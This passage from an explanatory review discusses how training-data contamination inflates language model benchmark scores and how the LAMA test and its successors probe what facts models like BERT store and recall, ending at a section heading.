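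Jiang and colleagues also tried a comparison that developers use to argue that overlap did no harm. They took the model whose training data included every SQuAD question and answer, and sorted the questions by Meta's rule. Contamination had raised the model's score on the test as a whole, but it scored 10.21 on the "dirty" questions and 11.37 on the rest. A developer who knew only these two figures might have concluded that the model had gained nothing from contamination. Comparing groups of questions can't reveal a benefit that all the groups share, and GPT-3's developers faced a similar difficulty with 93% or more of the questions flagged.

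Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran a larger experiment of this type. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. One model in each pair got only the web text. The other also got passages, biographies and test questions, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They had first removed matching documents from the web text, so they knew how often each item occurred.

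For models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test item in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests, including PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Training on some items gave little or no help with unseen items from the same test, which suggests that the models had memorised answers without getting better at the task.

The passages included Wikipedia articles about events too recent to be in the web text. Four copies of a passage made its wording measurably more predictable to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but the model only began to get better at reproducing the passage word for word at 16 copies. A test of word-for-word recall would therefore have missed the effect of four copies.

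Wei and colleagues also found that, for the same number of copies, models memorised text less well when the rest of the training data was larger. This suggests that Wikipedia's falling share does reduce memorisation, though larger models memorised more from fewer copies, which would increase it. Timing also had a strong effect. The finished model hadn't memorised inserted material that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when the material appeared only in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout. OLMo 2's developers used Wikipedia again in mid-training, a late stage when the model was more likely to memorise the articles.

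In *Hubble*, models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, couldn't answer the originals, but models trained on several paraphrases of a biography could still supply the person's details. When the paraphrases were repeated many times, the larger model recalled those details from a name alone better than it did after training on exact copies. Facts from Wikipedia also appear across the web in many wordings, so a model may learn them well even if it can't recite the article. None of the *Hubble* tests supplies a passage to read, so the experiment can't show how much this knowledge would raise a reading comprehension score.

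### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check for overlap only if developers publish the training data or report their own results. Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers and found that nine developers had done one or the other. Four of the models, including OLMo, had public training data. For the other five, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2, the developers had published overlap figures or described how they removed test material. The remaining 21 models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok-2, for which the researchers found no analysis, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which they found too little detail about the method. The survey stops at September 2024, so it doesn't cover the companies' current models.

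Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who publish a test score should also publish how much the test overlaps with the model's training data, much as statisticians give a confidence interval with an estimate. Developers choose which tests to report, so they know which ones to check. To show what can go wrong without this information, they cite a set of programming problems of which GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

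Outside testers can look for overlap by giving a model the start of a test item and seeing whether it completes the rest, or by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their original order than in a shuffled one. Zhang and colleagues consider these methods useful but unreliable, partly because a developer can train a model not to reveal its training data. Test designers can also put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can filter those files out of the training data. This does little for a Wikipedia test, because the original articles don't contain the string. Keeping the questions secret prevents question-answer overlap, but models can still train on the passages from Wikipedia.

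Three of the nine developers provided information only after Zhang and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also proposed a standard procedure for measuring overlap. Meta, Cohere and Writer were interested, but few developers adopted it because they had little incentive. Ettinger and colleagues were more open with *Olmo 3*, releasing both the training data and their program for finding test items in it. They point out that many developers release a finished model without its training data, which makes it hard for other researchers to tell whether a new training method works or the model had already seen the test.

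A newer proposal would let developers correct a score instead of only reporting the overlap. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, suggest that developers deliberately insert a few test items a known number of times. They can use these to learn how a memorised item looks from the model's output, and then estimate two probabilities for every other item: c, that it was in the training data, and p, that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. With y as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item contributes

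c × p + (1 − c) × y

to the corrected score. If the model answers correctly, c is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the item counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of a correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this on the *Hubble* models. Ten inserted items were enough to set up the simpler estimates of c, and inserting Wikipedia passages often worked in place of test questions. Items that had appeared only once were hard to detect. When four standard detectors had to tell one such PopQA item from an item absent from the training data, they were right only about 55% of the time, compared with at least 99% for items that had appeared 64 or 256 times. The method also uses the score of the model without inserted test items as the measure of true performance. That model had learned facts from the web too, so the correction removes the gain from training on the test items but not the gain from facts learned elsewhere.

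## What did the LAMA fact-recall test find?

A model may train on a Wikipedia article and still be unable to recall the facts in it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA ("language model analysis"), a test of how many facts a pretrained model can supply without a passage to read.

The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database of facts such as Wikidata. Building one from ordinary text takes separate programs to find names, work out whom or what each name refers to, and identify how those people or things are related, and errors build up across these steps. If a language model had already picked up the facts in pretraining, people could instead give it a sentence with a blank to fill in. The researchers therefore tested pretrained models without fine-tuning them.

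### From a fact to a score

Each fact in LAMA's main sources has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Dante, born-in, Florence). For most relations, the researchers wrote a template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They then filled in the subject and left the object blank to make a cloze statement, a sentence with one word removed for the model to fill in, such as "Dante was born in ___".

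The researchers rank the words that could fill the blank by the probability the model gives each one. They count the model as knowing the fact if the correct word ranks first.

A longer list of candidate words contains more wrong ones that could outrank the right answer. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, while that of ELMo, a slightly older model, has about 800,000. To make the comparison fair, Petroni and colleagues ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the tested models shared. Every answer also had to be a single token, so "Florence" could be an answer but "New York" couldn't. Models need extra settings to produce longer answers, and the researchers didn't want those settings to affect the scores.

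Some statements have several correct answers. Kenya, for example, has diplomatic relations with many countries. When testing one answer, the researchers removed the other known answers from the list, but they could remove only those in their data. *BEAR* (2024), which describes a similar later test, notes that LAMA still counts some correct answers as errors.

One published example is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", where the correct answer is "Florence". These were the top five words from BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models tested. The paper gives the logarithm of each word's probability, and raising e to that power gives the probability.

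| Rank | Word | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 | 17% |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 | 17% |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 | 15% |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 | 9% |
| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 | 8% |

BERT ranked "Rome" first by a margin that disappears when the scores are rounded, so it scored 0 on this fact. It would have scored 1 if the correct answer only had to be among its top ten words. All five words are Italian cities, which a model could have guessed from Conti's name without having learned anything about him.

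The main measure is precision at one, or P@1, the share of cloze statements for which the model ranks the correct word first. Petroni and colleagues calculated it for each relation and then averaged the relations. In one part of LAMA, BERT-large scored 16.1% on places of birth, 1.4% on dates of birth and 14.0% on places of death, so its overall score was

(16.1 + 1.4 + 14.0) ÷ 3 = 10.5%.

Places of birth make up more than half of those facts but only a third of the score.

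### Four sources of facts

LAMA draws on four existing collections. One of them, Google-RE, contains facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues used three of its five relations and dropped the other two because most of their answers were longer than one token. Many of the people in Google-RE are obscure. For example, Hugging Face's *LAMA*, a public copy of the test, includes an item on the birth year of Peter F. Martin, a member of Rhode Island's House of Representatives.

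T-REx is larger and more varied. Its facts come from Wikidata, and a program matched them to Wikipedia sentences that state them. The researchers used 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each.

ConceptNet covers everyday knowledge, such as what ravens can do. For each fact, the researchers looked for a sentence that volunteers had contributed to a common-sense project, rather than writing a template. The sentence had to contain both the subject and the object, and they blanked out the object. These facts have no matching Wikipedia sentences.

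The last part consists of questions from SQuAD, which the researchers rewrote by hand as cloze statements.

| Source | Facts | Relations | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 3 | Peter F. Martin (born ___) | 1941 |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 41 | iPod Touch is produced by ___ | Apple |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | Ravens can ___ | fly |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | The theory of relativity was developed by ___ | Einstein |

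### How well BERT did

Petroni and colleagues tested six models: two sizes of BERT, two versions of ELMo, and two next-word prediction models trained on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had released only a small version, which answered less than 1% of Natural Questions correctly. BERT-large had the highest overall score on each of the four sources.

| P@1, % | BERT-large | Commonest answers first | Relation extractor, with help | DrQA |
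|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 | – |
| T-REx | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 | – |
| ConceptNet | 19.2 | 4.8 | – | – |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | – | – | 37.5 |

The second column of scores comes from a simple rule that ignores the subject. For each relation, it ranks words by how often they are the correct answer in the test. If "French" were the most common answer for people's native language, the rule would put "French" first for everyone. The rule scored 22.0% on T-REx because a few answers are very common. Because it counts the test's own answers, which a real model doesn't have, its score is the highest a model could get by always ranking the same word first for a given relation. BERT-large beat it by only about 10 points on T-REx.

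The relation extractor is a program that reads a sentence and lists the facts it finds. Petroni and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts. They also allowed for mistakes with names, giving the program credit for finding any fact of the right type in the sentence even if it had picked out the wrong subject or object. Without that allowance, it scored only 1.2% on Google-RE and 6.1% on T-REx.

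BERT-large, with no sentences to read, did better than the assisted extractor on Google-RE and almost as well on T-REx. This was striking because nobody had trained BERT to store facts, though the extractor's weakness may explain the result as much as BERT's memory does.

### Which facts BERT could supply

The T-REx average hides large differences between relations.

| Type of relation in T-REx | Relations | BERT-large | Commonest answers first |
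|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, such as a country's capital | 2 | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many-to-one, such as a person's place of birth | 23 | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Many-to-many, such as diplomatic relations | 16 | 24.3% | 22.0% |

A rule that gives the same answer every time gets almost no capitals right, because each country has its own. BERT-large's 74.5% on capitals is therefore the best evidence in LAMA that it had stored facts about particular subjects, although it covers only two relations. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large barely beat the rule, so its score there is weak evidence of stored facts. On dates of birth in Google-RE, it scored 1.4%, slightly below the rule's 1.9%.

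BERT often ranked the correct word high without putting it first. On T-REx, the correct word was in the top ten about 60% of the time and in the top hundred about 80% of the time, out of about 21,000 candidates. But a high rank may show only that the model has learned what kind of word fits the blank. For Joe Cocker's record label, BERT-large ranked EMI, BMG and Universal above the correct answer, Capitol. Petroni and colleagues found that its wrong answers were generally of the right type.

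On T-REx, BERT-large did better when the object appeared more often in its training text, which the researchers had to reconstruct because the original was not available. How often the subject appeared made no such difference. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a model to recall more about people and places that appear more often in its training text. The result for objects might arise because BERT learns facts about common objects more easily, or because it favours common words when it guesses. Counting subjects and objects separately also doesn't show how often the training text stated the fact that connects them.

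BERT-large was also more likely to be right when it gave its first choice a higher probability, but those probabilities can still be far too high. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested BERT-large on a newer set of facts, each with a fixed list of possible answers. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model from Meta.

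### SQuAD questions without their passages

The SQuAD part of LAMA is by far the smallest, but it is the most closely related to reading comprehension. Petroni and colleagues chose 305 questions from SQuAD's development set, the public part researchers use to check their models. They picked questions that made sense without the passage and had one-token answers. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became the fill-in-the-blank statement "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

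BERT-large ranked the correct word first for 53 of the 305 questions (17.4%), with no passage to read, no search and no training in answering questions. DrQA, which can search Wikipedia, got 37.5% when the researchers limited it to one-token answers. When they counted the top ten answers, the gap narrowed to 6.4 percentage points, with 57.1% for BERT-large and 63.5% for DrQA.

So a model can answer some SQuAD questions without reading the passage, even if some of the 53 were guesses. For example, one item in Hugging Face's copy is "To emphasize the 50th anniversary of the Super Bowl the ___ color was used", and the answer is "gold". A model could guess this because fiftieth anniversaries are called golden, without having learned anything about that game. But general plausibility is probably enough to guess only a few of these answers, since the four models other than BERT scored only between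 1.6% and 4.3%.

BERT's top-ten score of 57.1% overstates the share of these questions it could have answered from memory, because a reading comprehension test accepts only one answer. With ten tries at the Super Bowl item, a model could succeed by listing common colours.

Later and much larger models did somewhat better. *Toolformer* (2023) reports that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters to BERT-large's 340 million, scored 26.8% on the SQuAD part of LAMA. OPT, with 66 billion, scored 21.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with BERT's. The researchers used only statements that end in the blank, because these models write from left to right, and they accepted the correct word anywhere in the first five words of the output.

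BERT's score of 17.4% without the passages applies only to the 305 selected questions, which are less than 3% of the 10,570 in SQuAD's development set. They are not a random sample, because the researchers left out questions like the one about an unnamed university's Shakespeare scholar. DrQA's scores also suggest that the selected questions were easier than most. It got 37.5% on them, but Chen and colleagues reported between 27.1% and 29.8% on the whole development set, depending on how they had trained it. Part of that difference may come from the limit to one-token answers.

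For the full set of 10,570 questions, LAMA shows only that BERT-large could supply at least 53 of the answers, or 0.5%. The true share is probably higher, because some of the other 10,265 questions also make sense on their own and have answers that a model may have memorised, including names of more than one word. LAMA gives no way to estimate how many such questions there are.

### Does a trained reader use what BERT remembers?

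Like any closed-book result, LAMA's scores don't show whether a model uses its stored facts when it has the passage. Developers also fine-tune BERT before testing it on SQuAD, which may make some of those facts harder to recall. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2021) measured this effect using LAMA's statements. The smaller BERT model processes text in 12 layers, and the original LAMA test uses only the output of the last one. Wallat and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed, trained a separate word predictor for each layer, and counted a fact as present if any layer's predictor ranked the correct word first.

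After Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer SQuAD questions, it could no longer supply 49% of the SQuAD facts it had supplied before, though it gained new ones equal to 11% of the original number. When they instead trained BERT to fill in blanks in SQuAD's text, it lost only 14% and gained 25%. Both models trained on SQuAD's text, so the text can't be the main reason for the larger loss. The researchers suggest that selecting an answer from a given passage requires less stored knowledge than filling in blanks.

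However, the fine-tuned model had also become worse at filling in blanks in general. Some of the missing facts may still have been in its weights in a form that the word predictors couldn't extract. About half of the facts remained, so this experiment doesn't rule out that the fine-tuned model used them.

A more recent experiment tested how well a model can read if it has stored very few facts about named people and places. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most of the names in their training text with codes such as PERSON184. They numbered the codes afresh in each document so that a model couldn't connect facts about the same person across documents. For comparison, they trained models of the same size on the original text. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on each test, replacing names with codes in the questions and passages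 for the models trained on codes.

The models trained on codes could recall almost nothing without the passage, but with it they did better than the ordinary models. On SQuAD, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 59.8% after training on codes and 55.9% after training on the original text. A model can therefore do at least as well on SQuAD with hardly any stored facts about names. The codes themselves may have helped, because they label each name as a person, a place and so on, which could make it easier to find the answer to a "who" question. The result also does not show whether an ordinary model uses the facts it has stored about names.

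### The researchers' own cautions

Petroni and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge the models contain. They wrote one template for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, and for some relations found another wording worked better. Other researchers later found prompts that raised BERT's scores.

The strict scoring could also make the scores too low. BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs", but the expected answer was "dog". It gave the politician Gordon Scholes's party as "Labour" instead of "Labor". For "Birds have ___", its top prediction was "wings", but the expected answer was "feathers".

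But 32.3% is a lower bound on the facts BERT had stored only if none of its correct answers were guesses, since correct guesses raise the score. Petroni and colleagues point out that although BERT-large beat the relation extractor on Google-RE, it may not have done so "for the right reasons". Its training data probably included the Wikipedia sentences that state those facts, but it may have learned only that certain subjects and objects tend to occur together. A model that had learned to associate Dante with Florence could correctly complete "Dante was born in ___", but it might also give Florence as his place of death, when he died in Ravenna. Poerner and colleagues later made a harder version of the test, LAMA-UHN, by removing items that a model could guess from the subject's name.

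Another experiment by Petroni and colleagues used real Wikipedia sentences instead of short templates. They took up to 100 facts for each T-REx relation, found ten sentences that stated each fact, and blanked out the object. BERT had probably seen many of these sentences in training, and on average it ranked the missing words near the top. But the original ELMo did almost as well, even though its 800 million words of training text included no Wikipedia.

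On the short templates, the same version of ELMo had scored 4.7% on T-REx, compared with BERT-large's 32.3%. The two results use different measures, and a model can rank the right words high on average without often putting them first. Still, full sentences probably helped ELMo by providing more clues. One sentence in Hugging Face's copy describes a principality with two heads of state, the Bishop of Urgell and "the President of ___". The words "President of" suggest a country, and the Spanish bishop might suggest one near Spain, so a model could rank "France" high without having seen the sentence. ELMo may also have learned some of the same facts from its own training text. Correctly filling in a blank in a Wikipedia sentence is therefore not good evidence that a model memorised that sentence, or even that it trained on Wikipedia.

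## Does a correct fill-in answer show that the model knows the fact?

LAMA's scoring can be wrong because a model may guess the right word, or fill in the wrong word for a fact it has stored.

### Names that give the answer away

Poerner and colleagues thought that BERT often answered like their imaginary quiz contestant, who guessed actors' native languages from their names. BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, did this with five French-speaking actors. It gave French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane.

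LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is a version of LAMA made to test how much guesses based on names added to BERT's score. It uses two filters to remove items from LAMA. One removes any item whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This filter deleted 12% of all items and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The other filter checks people's names in items about languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. For Jean Marais, the researchers gave BERT the statement "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and then the same statement with "Marais". If "French" was among BERT's top three predictions for either name, they deleted the item. The filter removed 58% of the items about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

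| P@1 on Google-RE and T-REx combined, % | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| After removing answers contained in the name | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 |

BERT-base lost almost a third of its score and BERT-large a quarter. These losses don't measure exactly how much BERT guessed, because it may well have stored the fact that Fiat makes the Fiat Multipla. But the deleted items weren't simply easier in general. Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT-base that received a list of numbers summarising how Wikipedia describes the subject, instead of the subject's name. This version couldn't use the spelling of the name, and its score fell only from 29.1% on all items to 28.2% on LAMA-UHN.

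Cruder guesses can still succeed on LAMA-UHN. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report that always giving a relation's most common answer scores 23.8% on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, while BERT-base scores 21.8%.

Larger models guess from such cues too. To study where GPT-2 XL stores facts, researchers had used 1,209 facts that it completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers probably relied on cues such as names. They also found 365 facts about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had so few visits that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts.

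### Answers that come from the template

The wording around the blank can suggest an answer by itself. "Was born in ___" calls for a city, and London is a better guess than Ulm if the subject is unknown. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how far this explains BERT-large's score on T-REx.

In LAMA, a relation's five most common answers cover 48% of its items on average. Cao and colleagues built a new set of facts from Wikidata, called WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations, but every answer to a relation occurs equally often, so the five most common cover only 8% of the items. BERT-large's five most frequent predictions covered 58% of the items in LAMA and still covered 52% in WIKI-UNI, whereas a model that recalled each fact would have spread its predictions as evenly as the answers. BERT-large's P@1 fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

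The researchers then hid the subject as well, leaving statements such as "___ was born in ___", and compared BERT's predictions for the second blank with those it made when the subject was included. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. Cao and colleagues concluded that BERT's predictions were based mainly on the template, with a moderate influence from the subject.

A model that gave one fixed answer for each relation would have got at most 1.7% of WIKI-UNI right on average, while BERT-large got 16.5%. Some of the difference must come from the subjects, though perhaps only from their names. Guessing in LAMA may not explain all of the drop in accuracy from LAMA to WIKI-UNI, because WIKI-UNI also has more items with rare answers, which BERT may have had less chance to learn.

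Another way to estimate guessing is to test a model on facts that can't have been in its training data. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, collected 34,637 facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, after BERT's training. BERT-base scored 18.8% on them and 29.1% on T-REx. If all the facts were new to BERT, guessing could account for nearly two-thirds of its T-REx score. But a new page can be about an old subject that other pages in the training data may have mentioned, and the two sets have different mixes of relations.

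### Negated and misleading prompts

Someone who knows that birds can fly won't say that birds cannot fly. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's statements and checked whether BERT's top answer changed. BERT-large's top answer was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". Its top answer stayed the same for 45% of many-to-one facts in T-REx, such as places of birth, and for 42% of the SQuAD items.

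This shows that BERT often ignored "not", but it doesn't show that BERT lacked the fact. A model that has stored a strong link between birds and flying could answer "fly" with or without the "not". Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT had seen too few negated sentences. They trained a new BERT on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. It memorised about 90% of those statements but completed only about 20% of unseen ones correctly. After they fine-tuned it to classify statements as true or false, it classified every unseen one correctly.

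In the same paper, BERT-large was given statements it had already completed correctly, this time with a misleading word in front. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it answered "talk", and given "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___", it answered "Microsoft". The table gives the percentage of these statements that BERT-large got wrong once the misleading word was added.

| Text added before "Munich is located in ___" | Capitals | Many-to-one facts | SQuAD |
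|---|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 13 | 22 | 33 |
| The right answer for a different subject ("Somalia?") | 21 | 48 | – |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked high ("Prussia?") | 30 | 60 | 69 |
| The same wrong answer, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 28 | 41 | 61 |

On places of birth in Google-RE, a well-chosen wrong answer made BERT-large miss 99.5% of the items it had answered correctly, so whatever it had stored about those people was easy to override. Answers about capitals were the hardest to override. The SQuAD column covers only 51 items.

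Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT was matching patterns more than recalling facts, but the experiment can't completely separate the two. In ordinary text, a word that has just appeared is quite likely to appear again, so a model trained on such text may favour that word even if it has also stored the right answer. The same tendency to reuse nearby words would often help in a reading comprehension test.

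### Looking for a better prompt

LAMA has one hand-written template for each relation in T-REx, and a model that learned a fact from differently worded sentences might fail to recall it from that template. For example, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but correctly completed "___ released the DirectX" with "Microsoft".

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better templates in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and object of a known fact and turned the connecting words into a template. They also translated existing templates into German and back to get paraphrases. They then used a separate set of facts to choose the most accurate template for each relation, or to learn how much weight to give each template when combining several.

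| P@1 on T-REx, % | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's original template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Correct with at least one template | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Small changes in a template's wording could have large effects on accuracy. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about sports positions raised accuracy by 23 points. Jiang and colleagues therefore agreed with LAMA's designers that its scores were only a lower bound on what a model knows. The figures in the bottom row are no more reliable as estimates of stored facts, because the model had dozens of chances to guess each answer.

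The better templates may also have helped BERT to guess. On where people worked, Cao and colleagues report that BERT scored 11.0% with LAMA's template, "x used to work in y", and 40.3% with one of the mined templates, "x was born in y". The mined template asks about birthplace, but it leads BERT to name cities that happen to be common answers in that part of the test.

In other cases, the original template was at fault. LAMA's template for citizenship, "x is y citizen", scored 0%, probably because it calls for a word like "Norwegian" when the test expects "Norway", while "x returned to y" scored 43.6%. Examples can also make clear what type of answer is expected. When Cao and colleagues put ten completed facts about other subjects before each statement, BERT-large's score rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. Most of the gain came from giving the right type of answer, such as a country. Among words of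 that type, the examples were about as likely to lower the correct answer's rank as to raise it.

### When training a prompt supplies the answers

Later researchers used computers to optimise the prompts. AutoPrompt searches for the string of tokens that gives the most correct answers on about 1,000 training facts for each relation, even if the string makes no sense to a person. OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, adjusts the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, so the prompt need not consist of real words. On T-REx, AutoPrompt raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 42.2%, and OptiPrompt raised it to 48.6%.

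Zhong and colleagues objected that the training facts help predict the test answers, even though none were in the test and learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't reveal where John Donne was born. They trained a simple word-counting program on the same facts, without a language model, and it got 24.6% of the test right. For example, it had learned that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA. Prompt training can also pick up such regularities. AutoPrompt's prompt for the positions people hold made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

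As a control, researchers trained prompts on a copy of BERT with random weights. This copy had stored no facts, so any correct answers must have come from the prompt training. AutoPrompt's prompts produced no correct answers, but OptiPrompt's produced some. When the researchers randomised only the numbers representing BERT's tokens, both methods produced some correct answers.

They then labelled each test fact "easy" if either the word-counting program or a randomised BERT fine-tuned on the training facts could predict it, and "hard" otherwise.

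| BERT-base, % correct | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's original templates | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased templates | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt added 34 points on the easy facts and only 9 on the hard ones, so most of the apparent gain in knowledge came from facts that a program could predict from the training examples. The 9-point gain on the hard facts is better evidence that the original templates missed facts BERT had stored, although Zhong and colleagues caution that some other program might predict those facts too. On capitals, where guessing helps least, none of the searched or trained prompts beat LAMA's hand-written ones, which scored 68.0%.

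### The same fact in different words

If a model has stored which channel first showed the television series *Homeland*, it should give the same answer to "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___". *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. Experts wrote or checked every template, so the collection should not include any that change the question, as "was born in" did when the question was where someone worked.

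Consistency here means the share of template pairs that produce the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose a relation has four templates, which make six pairs. If a model answers "Showtime" to three templates and "NBC" to the fourth, three of the six pairs agree, so its consistency is 50%.

BERT-large's consistency was 61.1%, even though the researchers made the task easier by limiting its choices to the possible answers for each relation. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original templates, 65.7% with at least one template, and 29.5% with every template.

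Consistent answers can be guesses too, so 29.5% isn't necessarily the share of facts that BERT-large firmly knew. A rule that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent and gets 23.1% right under every template. Saynova and colleagues put invented people, about whom a model can't have stored any facts, into similar templates. Llama 2 13B still often ranked the same answer in its top three for five or more wordings.

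ParaRel also provides some evidence that BERT-large stores facts. Elazar and colleagues found that the model's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right at least once and 48.1% on facts it never got right. We would expect this difference if the model had stored some of the facts in the first group, though common answers could also contribute.

### Testing models that write freely

LAMA's single-word blanks suit BERT better than models that write from left to right, which can't use words that come after the blank. *BEAR* avoids the problem by taking a list of possible answers, each of any length, and ranking them by the probability the model assigns to them. This works for both kinds of model, but it tests whether a model can pick out an answer, whereas a chat model usually has to produce one.

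Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, let models write their answers and checked whether the output contained the correct word. Their test, MyriadLAMA, extends LAMA-UHN. They wrote five templates for each relation by hand, used GPT-4 to paraphrase each one 19 times, and added alternative names for the subjects. This produced about 6.5 million prompts, or more than 260 for each combination of subject and relation.

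| Llama 3 8B on MyriadLAMA, % correct | Instructions only | With four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all templates | 34 | 73 |
| Best template for each relation | 71 | 77 |
| Correct with at least one prompt | 88 | 86 |

The four examples used the same template as the question but were about other subjects, so they didn't contain the fact being tested. Adding them more than doubled the average score. Much of that gain probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give, since the share of one-word answers rose from 16% to 92%. A model may therefore score low on free-text answers only because it gave the wrong kind of answer. As with BERT, the scores in the bottom row include lucky guesses, and here the model had hundreds of chances.

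### Never stored, or stored and not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel, tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. In the title, an empty shelf stands for a fact the model never stored, and a lost key for a fact it stored but can't recall.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average. They asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question at the end of it. The model made eight attempts at each task, without reasoning first. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the attempts at either task were correct, leaving out responses they couldn't grade.

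The recall test had four questions, which the model answered without seeing the text. In two of them, the model had to name the second thing mentioned in the article, such as the place where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two were reversed, so the model had to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each pair had one question worded much like Wikipedia and one worded more naturally. The model had to answer all four correctly more than half of the time.

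The researchers tested 13 models on the Wikipedia facts in their WikiProfile dataset. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When they could reason before answering, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Smaller models had stored fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

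Reasoning helps models answer questions like where Oasis first played, even though there is nothing to work out. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly produced better guesses. The researchers concluded that it mostly helps a model find a fact it already has.

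Reversed questions caused some of the failures. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it was reversed. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Wording had made a large difference to BERT, but the researchers found no significant difference between two wordings in 104 statistical comparisons. However, they tested only two careful wordings per question, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's accuracy depends partly on how common the name used for the subject is.

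In the storage test, the 116 words of context may help a model guess the answer. The researchers used a language model to filter out facts that the preceding text gave away, but such a filter will miss some. The recall test is strict, since a fact counts as not recalled if the model fails any of the four questions.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models much less help. They asked 16 open models questions with no passage and supplied only the first token of the correct answer. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made the models less accurate. The researchers also compared how models continued correct and incorrect beginnings of the same type that the models had given equal probability, because the correct token narrows down the possible answers. The models continued the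 correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they had stored at least some of these answers.

### What this means for a reading test

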